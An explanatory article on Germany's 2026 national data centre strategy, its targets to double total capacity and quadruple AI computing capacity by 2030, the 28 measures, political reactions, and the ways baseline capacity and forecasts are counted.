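# Germany's plan to double its data centre capacity by 2030

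## Germany's data centres before the plan

On 18 March 2026 the German cabinet adopted the country's first national data centre strategy, the *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Its targets for 2030 are to at least double Germany's data centre capacity from the 2025 level and to at least quadruple capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) and high-performance computing. Germany already had Europe's largest data centre market. Private companies had built most of it, and more than a third of the capacity was in and around Frankfurt am Main.

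### What a data centre is

A data centre is a building, or part of one, full of servers, which are computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. It also contains storage and network equipment, a power supply and a cooling system. The cooling has to run whenever the servers do, because they turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Batteries supply power for the first moments of a power cut, then emergency generators, usually diesel, take over.

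The industry usually measures the size of a data centre by its IT load, the maximum electrical power, in megawatts, that the site can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. This gives only a rough idea of how much computing the site does, because newer machines do more work per watt. The energy efficiency of standard servers rose by 26% a year between 2017 and 2022, according to *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), a market study by the Borderstep Institute for Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. The federal government (Bundesregierung) still uses IT load. In *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026), its reply of 31 July to questions from members of parliament, it defended IT load as the internationally accepted measure and the best one for comparison.

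Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Bitkom put the German average for 2025 at 1.43, which means that for every 100 kilowatt-hours the computers use, cooling, power conversion and other overhead take another 43. According to the strategy, the average in 2010 was 1.8.

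Bitkom estimated that German data centres used 21.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is a little under 60% of the roughly 37 terawatt-hours they would have used if all 2,980 megawatts of IT load had run at full power all year at a PUE of 1.43. The estimated consumption is about 4% of Germany's total electricity use and more than twice what its data centres used in 2010.

### Who runs them

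An organisation that needs computing power can keep servers on its own premises, as many German companies and public authorities still do, or rent space from a colocation company. The colocation company provides the building, power and cooling, and its customers install and run their own machines. The company therefore has only limited influence on how heavily those machines are used, which is a problem when a law holds it to an efficiency standard.

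A firm can also rent computing over the internet from a cloud provider, without owning any machines. The largest cloud providers are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Bitkom cites an estimate by Synergy Research, a market research firm, that hyperscalers account for 44% of the world's data centre capacity. They operate large sites of their own in many countries, but as of late 2025 they had practically none in Germany and rented colocation space there instead.

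In 2025 colocation passed half of Germany's data centre capacity for the first time, after growing by 17.5% in a year. Cloud services made up 49%, after growing by 16.5%. On-premise server rooms and "edge" sites (small data centres close to their users, for applications that cannot tolerate delay) together made up more than a third. The shares add up to more than 100% because colocation and cloud overlap heavily. Many of the same megawatts are counted once for the colocation operator that rents out the space and again for the cloud provider that uses it.

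The big cloud companies, or hyperscalers, may not remain tenants in Germany. Colliers' *Data Center Deutschland* (2026) counted €1.2 billion of data centre property deals in the country in 2025. Deals of between €100 million and €200 million, all for land to develop as hyperscale sites, made up 62% of that sum. Bitkom also thinks it conceivable that hyperscalers will increasingly run their own data centres in Germany, as they do elsewhere.

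High-performance computing sites use thousands of processors to work on a single problem, such as a climate simulation, while ordinary data centres handle many small, unrelated jobs. Training an AI model is a similar task to running such a simulation, and the government counts both kinds of computing together in its target. Germany's leading research supercomputers are publicly funded and located at three national centres, in Stuttgart, Jülich and Garching near Munich. The Stuttgart centre, HLRS, told the government that scientific centres run at 5 to 20 megawatts and commercial ones at up to 100.

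In AI hardware, though, research was far ahead of business. The largest German research system for AI, JUPITER in Jülich, was to have about 24,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). Bitkom reported that the largest known commercial AI installation in the country in late 2025 belonged to the AI company Aleph Alpha and had 512 GPUs. The study had no data on how much AI hardware the hyperscalers kept in their rented German halls, so the real commercial total was certainly higher. Unlike the United States, which had several, Germany had no very large data centre that served only AI.

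### The market in 2025

Germany had about 2,000 data centres with an IT load above 100 kilowatts. About 100 of them exceeded 5 megawatts. These large sites held 48% of national capacity, or roughly 15 megawatts each on average. The strategy takes the 48% figure from the 2024 edition of the Borderstep study, and Bitkom rounded it to half when it announced the 2025 results. Installations below 100 kilowatts, often just a server room or a cupboard, made up 27% of the national total.

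Large sites are driving the growth. Their capacity has risen almost fivefold since 2010, while that of sites between 100 kilowatts and 5 megawatts has somewhat more than tripled. The whole market grew by 9% in 2025. Investors put €3.3 billion into buildings and their technical equipment that year, and Bitkom expected spending on computers, storage and network hardware to reach about €12 billion. This hardware costs more than the building and needs replacing much sooner.

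Germany has the most data centre capacity in Europe, but relative to the size of its economy it ranks in the middle, behind the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland. It has also been falling further behind the United States for years. Bitkom (2024) calculated that Germany's share of the world's servers had fallen from 3.5% in 2015 to 2.5%, and compared the country's 2.7 gigawatts of IT load in 2024 with 48 gigawatts in the United States. In early 2025, capacity in the four largest American markets was 43% higher than a year before, while in Frankfurt, the fastest-growing of Europe's four big established markets, it was up 13.7%.

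### Why Frankfurt, and why growth is moving

Companies built data centres in Frankfurt to be near DE-CIX, an internet exchange, and the city's banks, which were large customers. At DE-CIX, internet providers, cloud companies and other networks exchange traffic directly. A server nearby can reach many networks through very few nodes. This shortens the delay before a user gets an answer, because delay depends on the number of nodes the traffic passes through as well as the distance it travels.

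After that, the existing cluster attracted more data centres. They benefit from being near others with which they exchange data, an effect the industry calls data gravity, and specialist builders and suppliers settle where the work is. The region has been Germany's main data centre location for more than 20 years. Bitkom puts its installed capacity at over 1,100 megawatts. The property firm CBRE found a vacancy rate of 3% in 2025, less than half the average of the large European markets, and another property firm, Cushman & Wakefield, found less than 1%.

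The electricity grid around Frankfurt has little connection capacity left, and suitable land is scarce and expensive. Industrial and logistics plots in the area sell for about €350 per square metre, according to Colliers, while hyperscalers in Germany pay more than €1,000 per square metre for sites of at least five hectares. The data centre cluster has begun to spread beyond Hesse into Rhineland-Palatinate and Bavaria.

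Some of the growth is going further. State-by-state figures from Bitkom (2025) make the shift visible:

| State | Installed IT load, 2025 (MW) | Announced projects (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse (with Frankfurt) | 1,131 | 1,805 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia (with the Rhineland) | 378 | 750 |
| Brandenburg (around Berlin) | 44 | 888 |

Brandenburg's announced capacity is twenty times its existing capacity, though announcements are a weak guide to what companies will build, and a few very large projects can distort a state's total. The state has land close to Berlin's customers and network connections. GTAI, the federal trade and investment agency, ranks Berlin-Brandenburg sixth in Europe, although the region had only a few data centres until recently. The Rhineland's attraction is its position on the electricity grid. The strategy names the Rhenish mining area, a lignite district west of Cologne,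 as an example of a favourable grid location, and Microsoft has already committed to sites there.

AI could further loosen the tie to Frankfurt. Distance matters for a bank's payment system or a video call because they need fast responses. Training an AI model takes weeks and doesn't require instant responses. Bitkom expects an adequate grid connection, cheap power and a high share of renewable electricity to determine where data centres for training are built. On those criteria, Brandenburg competes with Scandinavia as well as with Hesse.

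### From the coalition agreement to the cabinet

The strategy goes back to the 2025 coalition agreement between the centre-right CDU and CSU and the centre-left SPD. The parties promised to speed up data centre construction, especially in eastern Germany, and to make spare grid capacity easier to find (SPD, 2025). They also promised to bring at least one "AI gigafactory", a very large AI computing site under a European Union programme, to Germany, and linked it to a plan for 100,000 GPUs. Coalition agreements are not legally binding. The law firm Bird & Bird described this one as a memorandum of understanding and took its seven uses of "data centre" as a sign of new political interest.

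The Bundestag, the federal parliament, elected Friedrich Merz of the CDU as chancellor on 6 May 2025. His government set up a new Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (the Digital Ministry) under Karsten Wildberger. The internet industry association eco soon urged the government to pool responsibility for data centres in the new ministry. The ministry took charge of the strategy, but other authorities kept most of the powers that affect data centre developers.

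The Digital Ministry opened a public consultation on 21 August 2025, according to the German Datacenter Association's *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register. It drew more than 100 responses, including from industry, research centres and state governments. A draft followed in January 2026. The ministries then had to agree on a common text, which the law firm Gleiss Lutz's briefing *Data centre update* also records. Wildberger presented the result jointly with the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, as heise online's *Data centers* reported. Insurance Journal (2026) dated the announcement to Tuesday 17 March, one day before the cabinet's decision.

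### Who controls what

The strategy is a statement of intent. It binds neither the government nor parliament, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out, and most of its measures need a further law, regulation or decision. The power to take those decisions lies with many different bodies:

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Digital Ministry | Leads the strategy and tracks its measures; plans the federal administration's move to the cloud |
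| Economics Ministry | Drafts energy law; screens foreign takeovers |
| Finance Ministry | Drafts tax law, including the rules that divide business tax among municipalities |
| Housing Ministry | Drafts federal building and zoning law |
| Research Ministry | Funds research computing and research on data centre technology |
| Federal Network Agency | Regulates the fees for using the electricity grid |
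| Grid operators | Grant or refuse connections to their networks |
| The 16 states | Set state building law and regional plans; their authorities handle most permits |
| Municipalities | Draw up local zoning plans; set the rate of the municipal business tax |
| European Union | Approves state aid; runs the gigafactory competition; sets common efficiency rules |

The decisions that matter most to a developer are in the lower half of the table. A municipality's zoning plan must allow a data centre on the site. The building then needs a permit under state law, which takes up to about six months. If the emergency generators have a combined thermal input of more than 50 megawatts, they need a separate emissions permit, which involves public participation and takes around seven months from a complete application. Federal law sets many of the rules for these procedures, but state and municipal authorities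 apply them, and Slaughter and May found no fast track and no single nationwide procedure. In *Germany's national Data Centre Strategy*, the law firm Ashurst expects the federal system to limit what the federal government can do.

The Economics Ministry can prohibit a buyer from outside the EU from acquiring 10% or more of the voting rights in a company with a data centre of at least 3.5 megawatts and ten server racks. The buyer must notify the ministry of the purchase. A foreign company that builds a new data centre generally needs no such clearance.

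The federal government does not build commercial data centres itself. As of July 2026 it had no subsidy programme specifically for their construction, and it told parliament that it kept no complete list of the sites companies were planning or building, partly because these were essentially private investments.

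## What the cabinet adopted on 18 March 2026

The cabinet adopted a policy paper, and the Digital Ministry forwarded it to the Bundestag as a notification the same day. Parliament can debate a notification but does not pass or amend it. In the debate on 16 April, Carolin Wagner, an SPD member, reminded the house that it was discussing a strategy, not a bill (verbatim record in Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2026).

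In practice, the cabinet agreed on a work programme for its own ministries. It has 28 measures: ten on energy and sustainability, six on sites and land, and twelve on technology and sovereignty. The strategy gives developers no right to a grid connection, a permit or a subsidy. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026), told clients that the strategy made Germany easier to present as a place to invest, but that each project's finances would still depend on energy, permits and costs.

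### The 28 measures

The German government grouped the measures by subject. The table sorts them by what the government promises to do, which gives a better idea of how much is likely to get done. Many measures combine several promises, so the table classifies each by its main one.

| Field | Measure | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | New procedure for allocating connections to the transmission grid | Propose rules |
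| Energy | Better procedure for distribution grids, with more openness about spare capacity | Propose rules |
| Energy | Model contracts for flexible connection agreements | Talks and appeals |
| Energy | Common technical requirements for grid connections | Talks and appeals |
| Energy | Dialogue between data centre and energy companies on renewable power | Talks and appeals |
| Energy | More practical rules on efficiency and waste heat | Propose rules |
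| Energy | EU efficiency label and minimum standards | Lobby in Brussels |
| Energy | Continued federal subsidies for renewable energy and grid costs | Spend money |
| Energy | Electricity price compensation for data centres | Lobby in Brussels |
| Energy | Consideration for data centres in the new system of grid fees | Talks and appeals |
| Land | Concept for preferred data centre areas | Examine or plan |
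| Land | Criteria and guidance for municipalities choosing sites | Examine or plan |
| Land | Expansion of fibre and mobile networks | Propose rules |
| Land | Special apportionment rule for the municipal business tax | Examine or plan |
| Land | "Practice check" of planning and permit procedures | Examine or plan |
| Land | Exchange of good practice with states and municipalities | Talks and appeals |
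| Technology | At least one AI gigafactory in Germany | Spend money |
| Technology | EU rules to speed up the growth of European AI and cloud capacity | Lobby in Brussels |
| Technology | More AI computing for the national network of research computers | Spend money |
| Technology | Quantum computers for research and computing centres | Spend money |
| Technology | More use of cloud services in public administration | Examine or plan |
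| Technology | Joint European projects on cloud, AI and chips | Spend money |
| Technology | Research on sustainable data centre technology | Spend money |
| Technology | Research and cooperation on cybersecurity | Spend money |
| Technology | Easier public procurement of European AI and cloud services | Lobby in Brussels |
| Technology | More European technology in data centres | Lobby in Brussels |
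| Technology | Sovereign cloud platform for AI in public administration | Spend money |
| Technology | "Digital Sovereignty" platform for government, business and research | Talks and appeals |

Eight measures mainly involve spending, and seven of those are in the technology field. Only four measures would lead to new rules from the federal government. In the energy field, six of the ten measures depend on persuading others, such as the grid operators, the Federal Network Agency or the European Commission.

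### How firm the wording is

The firmest wording in the document is that the government "will submit proposals" on the allocation of grid connections and on an amendment of the Energy Efficiency Act. This commits ministers to producing drafts but leaves their content open. On efficiency, the government writes only that the PUE requirements should become more pragmatic.

*Data Centre Strategy Remains Too Vague on Electricity Prices and Energy Efficiency* (2026), by the association eco, compares the adopted text with the January draft, which was more specific. In January the ministry had announced that the legal limits would apply to a data centre's design PUE, which its planners calculate, instead of the PUE measured in operation. The text adopted in March no longer included that commitment.

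The government promises to examine a special apportionment rule for the municipal business tax. Its wording on land is even weaker, stating that it "could" make sense to designate certain areas as especially suitable and "possibly" to market them, and that the government will develop a concept. Rinke and Burger (2026), reporting for Reuters on the eve of the decision, made both measures sound settled, writing that the tax would go to the town that attracts a data centre and that the plan included dedicating land for development.

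The government says it will "advocate" its preferred result on matters decided in Brussels. One example is electricity price compensation, which reimburses energy-intensive companies for part of the carbon costs in their power bills. Data centres are not an eligible sector, and the Commission would have to recognise them on evidence that they meet its thresholds. The government also wants the planned EU Cloud and AI Development Act to contain binding requirements and incentives for using European technology in data centres. Other EU governments and the European Parliament would have to agree to these provisions.

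The talks include a dialogue between data centre operators and energy companies on long-term power contracts and on-site renewable generation. The appeals require even less of the government. In them, it calls on grid operators to work out technical requirements with the industry as quickly as possible, and says that the new system of grid fees "should" take account of data centres because those that can shift their consumption or reuse their heat help the grid and the climate.

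Some of the spending measures are concrete. The Research Ministry is to invite funding applications for sustainable data centre technology in 2026, and the government is running a tender for the sovereign cloud platform. Others continue existing policy. The government plans to keep using the federal budget to pay for renewable electricity support and part of the cost of the transmission grid.

The government set itself a date for only two of the 28 measures, the research funding call and the Energy Efficiency Act amendment. The other dates in the list are for decisions by EU bodies. None of the measures comes with a sum in euros or an estimate of the megawatts it would add.

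### Deadlines, monitoring and money

The government wants to start all the measures within 12 months, and to complete them in that time "as far as possible and appropriate". The March 2027 deadline therefore applies to starting work. A first meeting would be enough to start a dialogue, and several of the spending programmes were already running before the cabinet met.

The Digital Ministry tracks the status and results of every measure, including other ministries' measures. Each year the government is to publish an updated plan that reports progress and adds new measures. The government can add a proposal once it is ready to be carried out within the following 12 months. This should keep the plan practical, though it favours small steps over reforms that take several years to prepare.

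In its July 2026 reply to parliament, the German government said the first update is due 12 months after adoption and will cover the status and intended effect of each measure. To give the measures time to work, the government will first check the growth of capacity itself only at the end of the parliamentary term, due in early 2029. If capacity is behind schedule by then, a new government will have very little time to plan, connect and build large data centres before 2030.

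The strategy has no budget of its own. Any measure that requires additional federal spending is subject to a funding proviso (*Finanzierungsvorbehalt*), which means that the money has to come through the normal budget process. For one of the joint European projects, a network of edge computing sites, the government told parliament that at most €5 million was available in 2026 and that the draft budget for 2027 contained €80 million, which parliament could still change. Even €80 million is less than 1% of the data centre hardware spending that Bitkom expected for 2025.

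### Wildberger's case for the plan

Wildberger's first argument was about competition. He said on 17 March that Germany had "a lot of catching up to do" internationally, according to CGTN's *Germany sets fourfold AI capacity target for 2030* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News's *Germany vows to double data center capacity by 2030* reported his warning that the country could not keep pace in AI without a massive increase in capacity. In a letter to the coalition's members of parliament on 18 March, he wrote that AI and data centres were changing how Germany creates growth and prosperity. He also assured them that politicians would only suggest sites and private companies would make the final decision on where to build.

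In the Bundestag a month later, he called computing power the new raw material and data centres its refineries. He argued that AI can only emerge where there is data and enough computing power to process it, so a country that wants to develop and train its own models needs its own infrastructure. He said that a country that only uses technology controlled by others gives away a large part of its future, and that Germany was already in this position with cloud providers from outside Europe.

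The government's argument about digital sovereignty is weaker than its argument about capacity. Wildberger told the March press conference that every new data centre in Germany strengthens the country's digital sovereignty. But the government notes in the strategy that non-European hyperscalers are subject to foreign laws that apply beyond the borders of the countries that made them, and that Germany's AI data centres rely on non-European hardware. A new site in Germany run by an American company adds capacity but solves neither problem. The government says it welcomes investors from outside the EU, although it mainly wants to strengthen German and European companies.

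Wildberger's public language was also firmer than the strategy's. One of its goals is to "strive for" competitive electricity prices, but in his letter he wrote "enable". He told the Bundestag that the government was clearing the backlog of applications for grid connections. The government had changed one regulation in late 2025, but in the strategy it promised only proposals for the wider reform. On 7 May, in a speech that the Bundesregierung published as *Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr* (2026), he said "we are doubling" capacity by 2030, where the cabinet had written "we want to".

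### First verdicts

The industry welcomed the targets but criticised the measures. Ralf Wintergerst, the president of Bitkom (2026), called the strategy an important signal but no great leap. He credited the coalition with being the first German government to have such a strategy, but said it too often stopped at general declarations of intent. He mainly called for relief on electricity costs for data centres and telecommunications networks. eco also thought the direction was right but said concrete help with power prices was missing. It objected to one of the few specific reference points in the text, the Blue Angel, a German environmental label that the government suggests as a guide for EU minimum standards. According to eco, few data centres have adopted the label because its criteria are too rigid.

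In *Rechenzentrumsstrategie: Viele Ziele, wenig Richtung*, Fingerhuth and Wißmann (2026), lawyers who advise investors, similarly found neither clear priorities nor binding measures. The lack of priorities matters because the list puts a new system for allocating grid connections on the same level as a discussion platform.

In the Bundestag, Ralph Brinkhaus of the CDU defended the plan as something voters could judge politicians by. He called the 28 measures measurable and told Wildberger that parliament would hold him to them. Parliament can check whether a proposal has arrived or a dialogue has begun, but it will find it harder to determine what either has contributed to capacity.

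Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens had asked the government in writing how it arrived at a fourfold increase in AI capacity, and said the answer was that there had been no analysis of demand. She argued that training models, running them for users and scientific computing need different facilities in different places, so a government that does not distinguish between them risks expensive mistakes. Wagner, whose party is in the coalition, also wanted a precise definition of who needs the capacity and for what. The government cites several outside forecasts in the strategy but concedes that future demand for AI computing is unclear.

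The other Green criticism was environmental. Anna Lührmann agreed that Germany needs more data centres, but accused the government of greenwashing for promising sustainability while drafting weaker efficiency rules. Sonja Lemke of Die Linke (the Left) put the same contradiction to Wildberger. He replied that Germany already had the world's most energy-efficient data centres, and did not address the draft law. In August the Grüne Bundestagsfraktion (2026), the Green parliamentary group, proposed letting residents see how much energy and water existing and planned data centres use.

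Before the government wrote the strategy, the campaign group urgewald asked the ministry to make sure that support for new data centres did not lock the country into fossil fuels, in its response to the *Konsultation "Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie"* (2025). The adopted strategy's goal is to run data centres entirely on renewable power. In it, the government acknowledges that some companies want to use fossil fuels where the grid cannot supply enough power. It plans to address this through the dialogue with the energy industry, but no measure rules out fossil-fuel plants. Three weeks after the decision, Table.Media reported in *Data centers: A lack of green electricity puts expansion at risk* (2026) that experts expected the expansion to cause additional carbon dioxide emissions.

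The far-right AfD objected to the reliance on renewables. Its speaker Robin Jünger said that servers need power around the clock, which certificates for green electricity do not provide, and called for a return to nuclear energy. His colleague Alexander Arpaschi considered the land measures feasible but pointed out that none of the 28 measures deals with training or recruiting workers, even though the government cites a forecast that the number of occupations with labour shortages, including IT and construction jobs, will double by 2029.

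Only Die Linke rejected the expansion itself. Lemke called it growth without a plan for how or for what purpose, and said large data centres would take power, land and water from other users while bringing municipalities few jobs and little tax revenue.

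## The two capacity targets and how they are counted

Both targets are multiples of Germany's capacity in 2025, so their size in megawatts depends on the estimate used for that year. The government uses the Borderstep Institute's estimate of 2,980 megawatts of IT load, which it calls the most comprehensive and therefore most reliable calculation. Doubling that by 2030 would mean 5,960 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts (GW).

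The starting point for AI is less exact. Borderstep estimated that AI and high-performance computing accounted for 15% of the total. The government puts that share at just under 500 megawatts, and four times that is about 2,000 megawatts. But 15% of the 2,980-megawatt total is 447 megawatts, while Bitkom's chart, published with the same study, shows 530, or nearly 18%. Depending on the starting figure, quadrupling could mean anything from 1,790 to 2,120 megawatts.

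### The growth required

Capacity that doubles in five years grows each year by a factor of 2^(1/5), about 1.15, which is 15% a year. For a quadrupling, the factor is 4^(1/5), about 1.32, or 32% a year. Both rates are more than double what Germany managed between 2020 and 2025, according to Bitkom's figures:

| | All capacity | AI and high-performance computing |
|---|---|---|
| IT load in 2020 (MW) | 2,210 | 300 |
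| IT load in 2025 (MW) | 2,980 | 530 |
| Yearly growth, 2020–2025 | 6% | 12% |
| Borderstep forecast for 2030 (MW) | 5,040 | 2,020 |
| Yearly growth in the forecast | 11% | 31% |
| Government target for 2030 (MW) | at least 5,960 | at least about 2,000 |
| Yearly growth for a doubling or quadrupling | 15% | 32% |

To double its capacity, Germany has to add almost 600 megawatts a year on average. In 2025 it added 250. For AI capacity, the required average is about 300 megawatts a year, compared with an average of 46 between 2020 and 2025.

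Most of this growth has to come from larger sites. Installations below 100 kilowatts, which Bitkom does not regard as data centres in the proper sense, make up 27% of the baseline capacity and are growing only slightly. If they stay at roughly 800 megawatts, the IT load of all other sites has to rise from about 2,180 megawatts in 2025 to 5,150 megawatts in 2030. That is almost 2.4 times as much, or growth of 19% a year.

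The first figures since the cabinet's decision show growth slightly below the required rate. According to Frischholz's *Rechenzentren*, published on the technology site ComputerBase on 3 November 2026, Bitkom puts total IT load in 2026 at 3,300 megawatts and the AI part at 670, up 11% and 26% from 2025. At the steady annual rates needed to meet the targets, 15% and 32%, Germany would have reached about 3,420 and 700 megawatts. One year is weak evidence of a trend, because a few large sites can open early or late, but the rates needed for the remaining four years have risen to about 16% and 33%.

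### How ambitious the targets are

In November 2025, four months before the cabinet adopted the strategy, Borderstep published a forecast of about 5,000 megawatts of total capacity in 2030, with AI and high-performance computing making up 40% of it. Bitkom headlined its slide on the subject with the prediction that AI data centres would grow fourfold by 2030. The AI target is therefore roughly what market researchers already expected without the strategy. The government may also have taken the number from the forecast, since it cites the forecast and, according to the Green politician Rebecca Lenhard, did not analyse demand.

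The overall target sounds more modest but is harder to reach. Borderstep expected total capacity to grow by 69%, so doubling it would require almost 1 GW more than forecast. The forecast growth depends on the base year. In its press release on the study, Bitkom compared 2030 with 2024 and said capacity would nearly double.

The government also does not explain in the strategy where the additional gigawatt should come from. If AI capacity only just reaches 2 GW, all other capacity has to grow by about 60% to meet the overall target, while Borderstep expected 23%. If other capacity grows by 23%, AI capacity has to reach about 2.9 GW, more than five times its 2025 level.

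A target that matches a forecast can still be difficult to meet. In the study, Bitkom made its forecast conditional on growth continuing as expected. It allowed for the failure of some announced projects, but also warned that scarce grid connections, uncertain regulation and slow permits could hold back construction. The government might have to remove some of these obstacles for the forecast to come true. By late 2025, companies had publicly announced projects totalling almost 5,500 megawatts. They would have to complete a little over a third of that capacity by 2030 to meet the forecast, and more than half to meet the government's target.

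Expectations have risen since then, but the size of the increase is uncertain. In 2024, Bitkom expected 4.8 GW in 2030. Its November 2026 forecast puts AI capacity in 2030 at more than 2.1 GW, or 36% of the total, which implies a total of about 5.8 GW. Frischholz also gives a total of 5 GW for 2030, which conflicts with that figure. If 5.8 GW is right, the market is now likely to come close to the overall target as well. The strategy could account for some of the increase, but the forecast doesn't separate its effect from that of rising AI demand.

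### Rival counts

The consultancy Deloitte put Germany's AI capacity in 2025 at 1.6 GW, three times Bitkom's figure. The figures differ mainly because Deloitte counted data centres that could run AI, while Borderstep estimated the systems actually used for AI or high-performance computing.

The number of data centres that count as "capable" of AI depends on how much conversion work is allowed for. Powerful AI servers produce so much heat in a small space that they often need liquid cooling. Apart from those used for research, German data centres were still almost entirely air-cooled in 2025, which made them only partly suitable. But operators can now buy equipment to run liquid-cooled servers in an air-cooled hall, and developers often design new sites for both types of cooling.

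The AI target is only meaningful if the government uses the same definition for 2025 and 2030, but its strategy mixes two. It describes the 15% share in 2025 as data centres that "are used" for AI and high-performance computing, but the 40% share in 2030 as data centres that "can be used" for them. Deloitte's broader count put capacity at 1.6 GW, so Germany needed only another 25% to reach 2 GW. If the government took that count as its baseline, a quadrupling would mean 6.4 GW.

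Deloitte expected Germany to need 4.8 GW for AI by 2030. This is an estimate of demand, so it does not contradict Borderstep's forecast that about 2 GW will exist by then. The German Datacenter Association (GDA), citing Deloitte, said in the government's consultation that Germany would be about 2.5 GW short by 2030.

The KIRA Center, a research organisation that works on AI policy, expected demand to rise sooner. The government's strategy cites the center's estimate that Germany will need 4.2 GW of AI capacity by 2028. At 32% growth a year, Germany would have about 1.15 GW by then, little more than a quarter of that need. KIRA's report, *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera, 2025), found that the data centres announced in Germany would fall far short of closing the gap. An earlier version by Fox and colleagues uses "AI capacity" to mean data centres with the most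 modern AI chips, for both training and running models, which is a narrower category than Deloitte's.

| Source | What it counts | 2025 | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | Systems used for AI and high-performance computing | 0.53 GW | 2.0 GW in 2030 (expected supply) |
| Government | The same, with a rounded baseline | just under 0.5 GW | at least 2 GW in 2030 (target) |
| Deloitte | Data centres capable of AI | 1.6 GW | 4.8 GW in 2030 (need) |
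| Fox and colleagues | Data centres with modern AI chips | – | 4.2 GW in 2028 (need) |

If either estimate of need is right, Germany could meet its AI target and still have less than half the capacity it requires. It would then also miss the strategy's aim that investment in computing capacity should keep up with demand. But both estimates are uncertain. The government notes that such studies give little detail about their assumptions and models. It also cites a study by the think tank Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, which found that demand for training and running models could change considerably in the coming years. KIRA's range for AI capacity in 2028 is 0.8 to 5.9 GW, depending on how ambitious Germany is. Its report is also partly an appeal to politicians, as it calls for AI computing to become a priority across all ministries.

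Bitkom's figure of 530 megawatts is also an estimate. The three national supercomputing centres, at no more than 20 megawatts each, would account for at most about 60 megawatts. The rest must be in other research institutes and in business, where banks, insurers, drug companies and small AI providers have begun to install their own systems. Rinke and Burger reported that non-German providers ran much of this capacity, though the Borderstep study had no data on the hyperscalers' share.

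Burtscher, in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (2026), a guest article for netzpolitik.org, described the government's plan as growth in total capacity from about 2 GW to more than 4 GW. The text that the cabinet adopted gives a starting point of 2,980 megawatts. Burtscher does not explain the difference, but leaving out installations below 100 kilowatts would lower the 2025 figure to about 2.2 GW, and doubling that would give about 4.4 GW, roughly what he describes.

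Burtscher also criticised studies like Borderstep's for relying on voluntary industry surveys, which he said give a distorted picture. This is only partly fair to the 2025 study, which describes a model of the country's server stock based on purchased data about server sales and IT spending. To divide the total among the states, the study used a database of 600 data centres, built from public sources and confidential information from operators, which covers about 60% of national capacity. The other 40% is mostly server rooms of companies and public authorities. Little public information exists on these, so the study allocated their capacity according to each state's economic output.

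Germany does not yet have a complete official count, which would be better than an industry estimate. The Economics Ministry first published a register of data centres in August 2026. Burtscher counted 319 sites that had reported by name and 166 that had reported anonymously, together about a quarter of the estimated 2,000 that have to report. Unless reporting improves, the government will have to judge its success in 2030 by an estimate made for an industry association.

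### Megawatts and computing power

The strategy's wording leaves some doubt about what should double. The introduction refers to "data centre capacity". The chapter on goals begins with a promise to at least double "computing capacity", but a few paragraphs later it states the goal as doubling IT load, without "at least". Before the cabinet's decision, heise online reported that both targets would be measured by connected load. The government confirmed in its July reply to parliament that it uses IT load.

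If the computing power that standard servers deliver per megawatt keeps growing by 26% a year, as it did between 2017 and 2022, it will double in three years and more than triple in five. Germany could then double its computing capacity by 2030 by replacing old servers with new ones, without adding any IT load. If it also doubled its IT load, its computing capacity would grow more than sixfold.

By the same calculation, quadrupling AI computing power would require only about 26% more IT load. These numbers are rough because the calculation is based on standard servers, AI chips develop differently, and operators keep old machines running for years. Even so, a target in megawatts requires far more construction than the same target in computing power would.

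IT load also includes capacity that nobody uses yet, so a finished hall counts in full before customers install their machines. Borderstep was unsure how quickly the new capacity would fill up. A megawatt of ten-year-old servers also counts as much as a megawatt of the latest AI chips. Germany could therefore reach both targets and still have less useful computing power than a country with the same IT load but newer, more heavily used hardware.

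### Germany, the United States and China

IT load is more useful for comparing countries, provided their hardware is of similar age. The figures for 2024, 2025 and 2030 in the table come from Bitkom's 2025 presentation. Those for 2035 are from its November 2026 forecast, as Frischholz reported them:

| IT load (GW) | 2024 | 2030 (forecast) | 2035 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 | 95 | 160 |
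| China | 38 | 64 | 90 |
| Europe | 16 | 28 | 37 |
| Germany | 3 (2025) | 5 | just under 10 |

Frischholz's wording doesn't make clear whether the American and Chinese figures are for 2030 or 2035. BRF's *USA und China bauen viel mehr Rechenzentren als Europa* gives them for 2035, when American capacity would be four times Europe's and Chinese capacity almost two and a half times.

Rinke and Burger described the German plan as a bid to catch up with the United States and China, and Wildberger had presented it as necessary to keep pace. On these figures, doubling to 6 GW by 2030 would keep Germany's IT load at about one-sixteenth of the United States' load, while the absolute gap would grow from 45 to 89 GW. The United States would add almost 8 GW a year on average, more than Germany's target for its total capacity in 2030.

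Germany would gain some ground on China, whose IT load was about 13 times Germany's and would be about 11 times as large in 2030. In gigawatts, the United States and China are extending their lead, as the headline of Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) says. In relative terms, Bitkom's forecasts for 2035 leave Germany about as far behind the United States as before and closer to China.

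Even keeping the same distance from the United States depends, for Germany, on a cautious forecast in which American capacity grows from 48 to 95 GW in six years. That is about 12% a year, far below the 43% growth in the four largest American markets in the year to early 2025. Those markets are not the whole country, but if the United States grows much faster than 12% a year, Germany will fall further behind even if it meets its target.

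The same applies to Germany's share of the world total. *KI treibt weltweite Rechenzentrumskapazität bis 2035 auf das Vierfache*, a summary of a study by the consultancy Roland Berger, forecasts that global capacity will quadruple to as much as 340 GW by 2035 while Europe's share falls. Quadrupling in ten years is the same average pace as doubling in five, so Germany would roughly hold its share if it doubled its capacity by 2030 and again by 2035. Bitkom expects German capacity to triple between 2026 and 2035.

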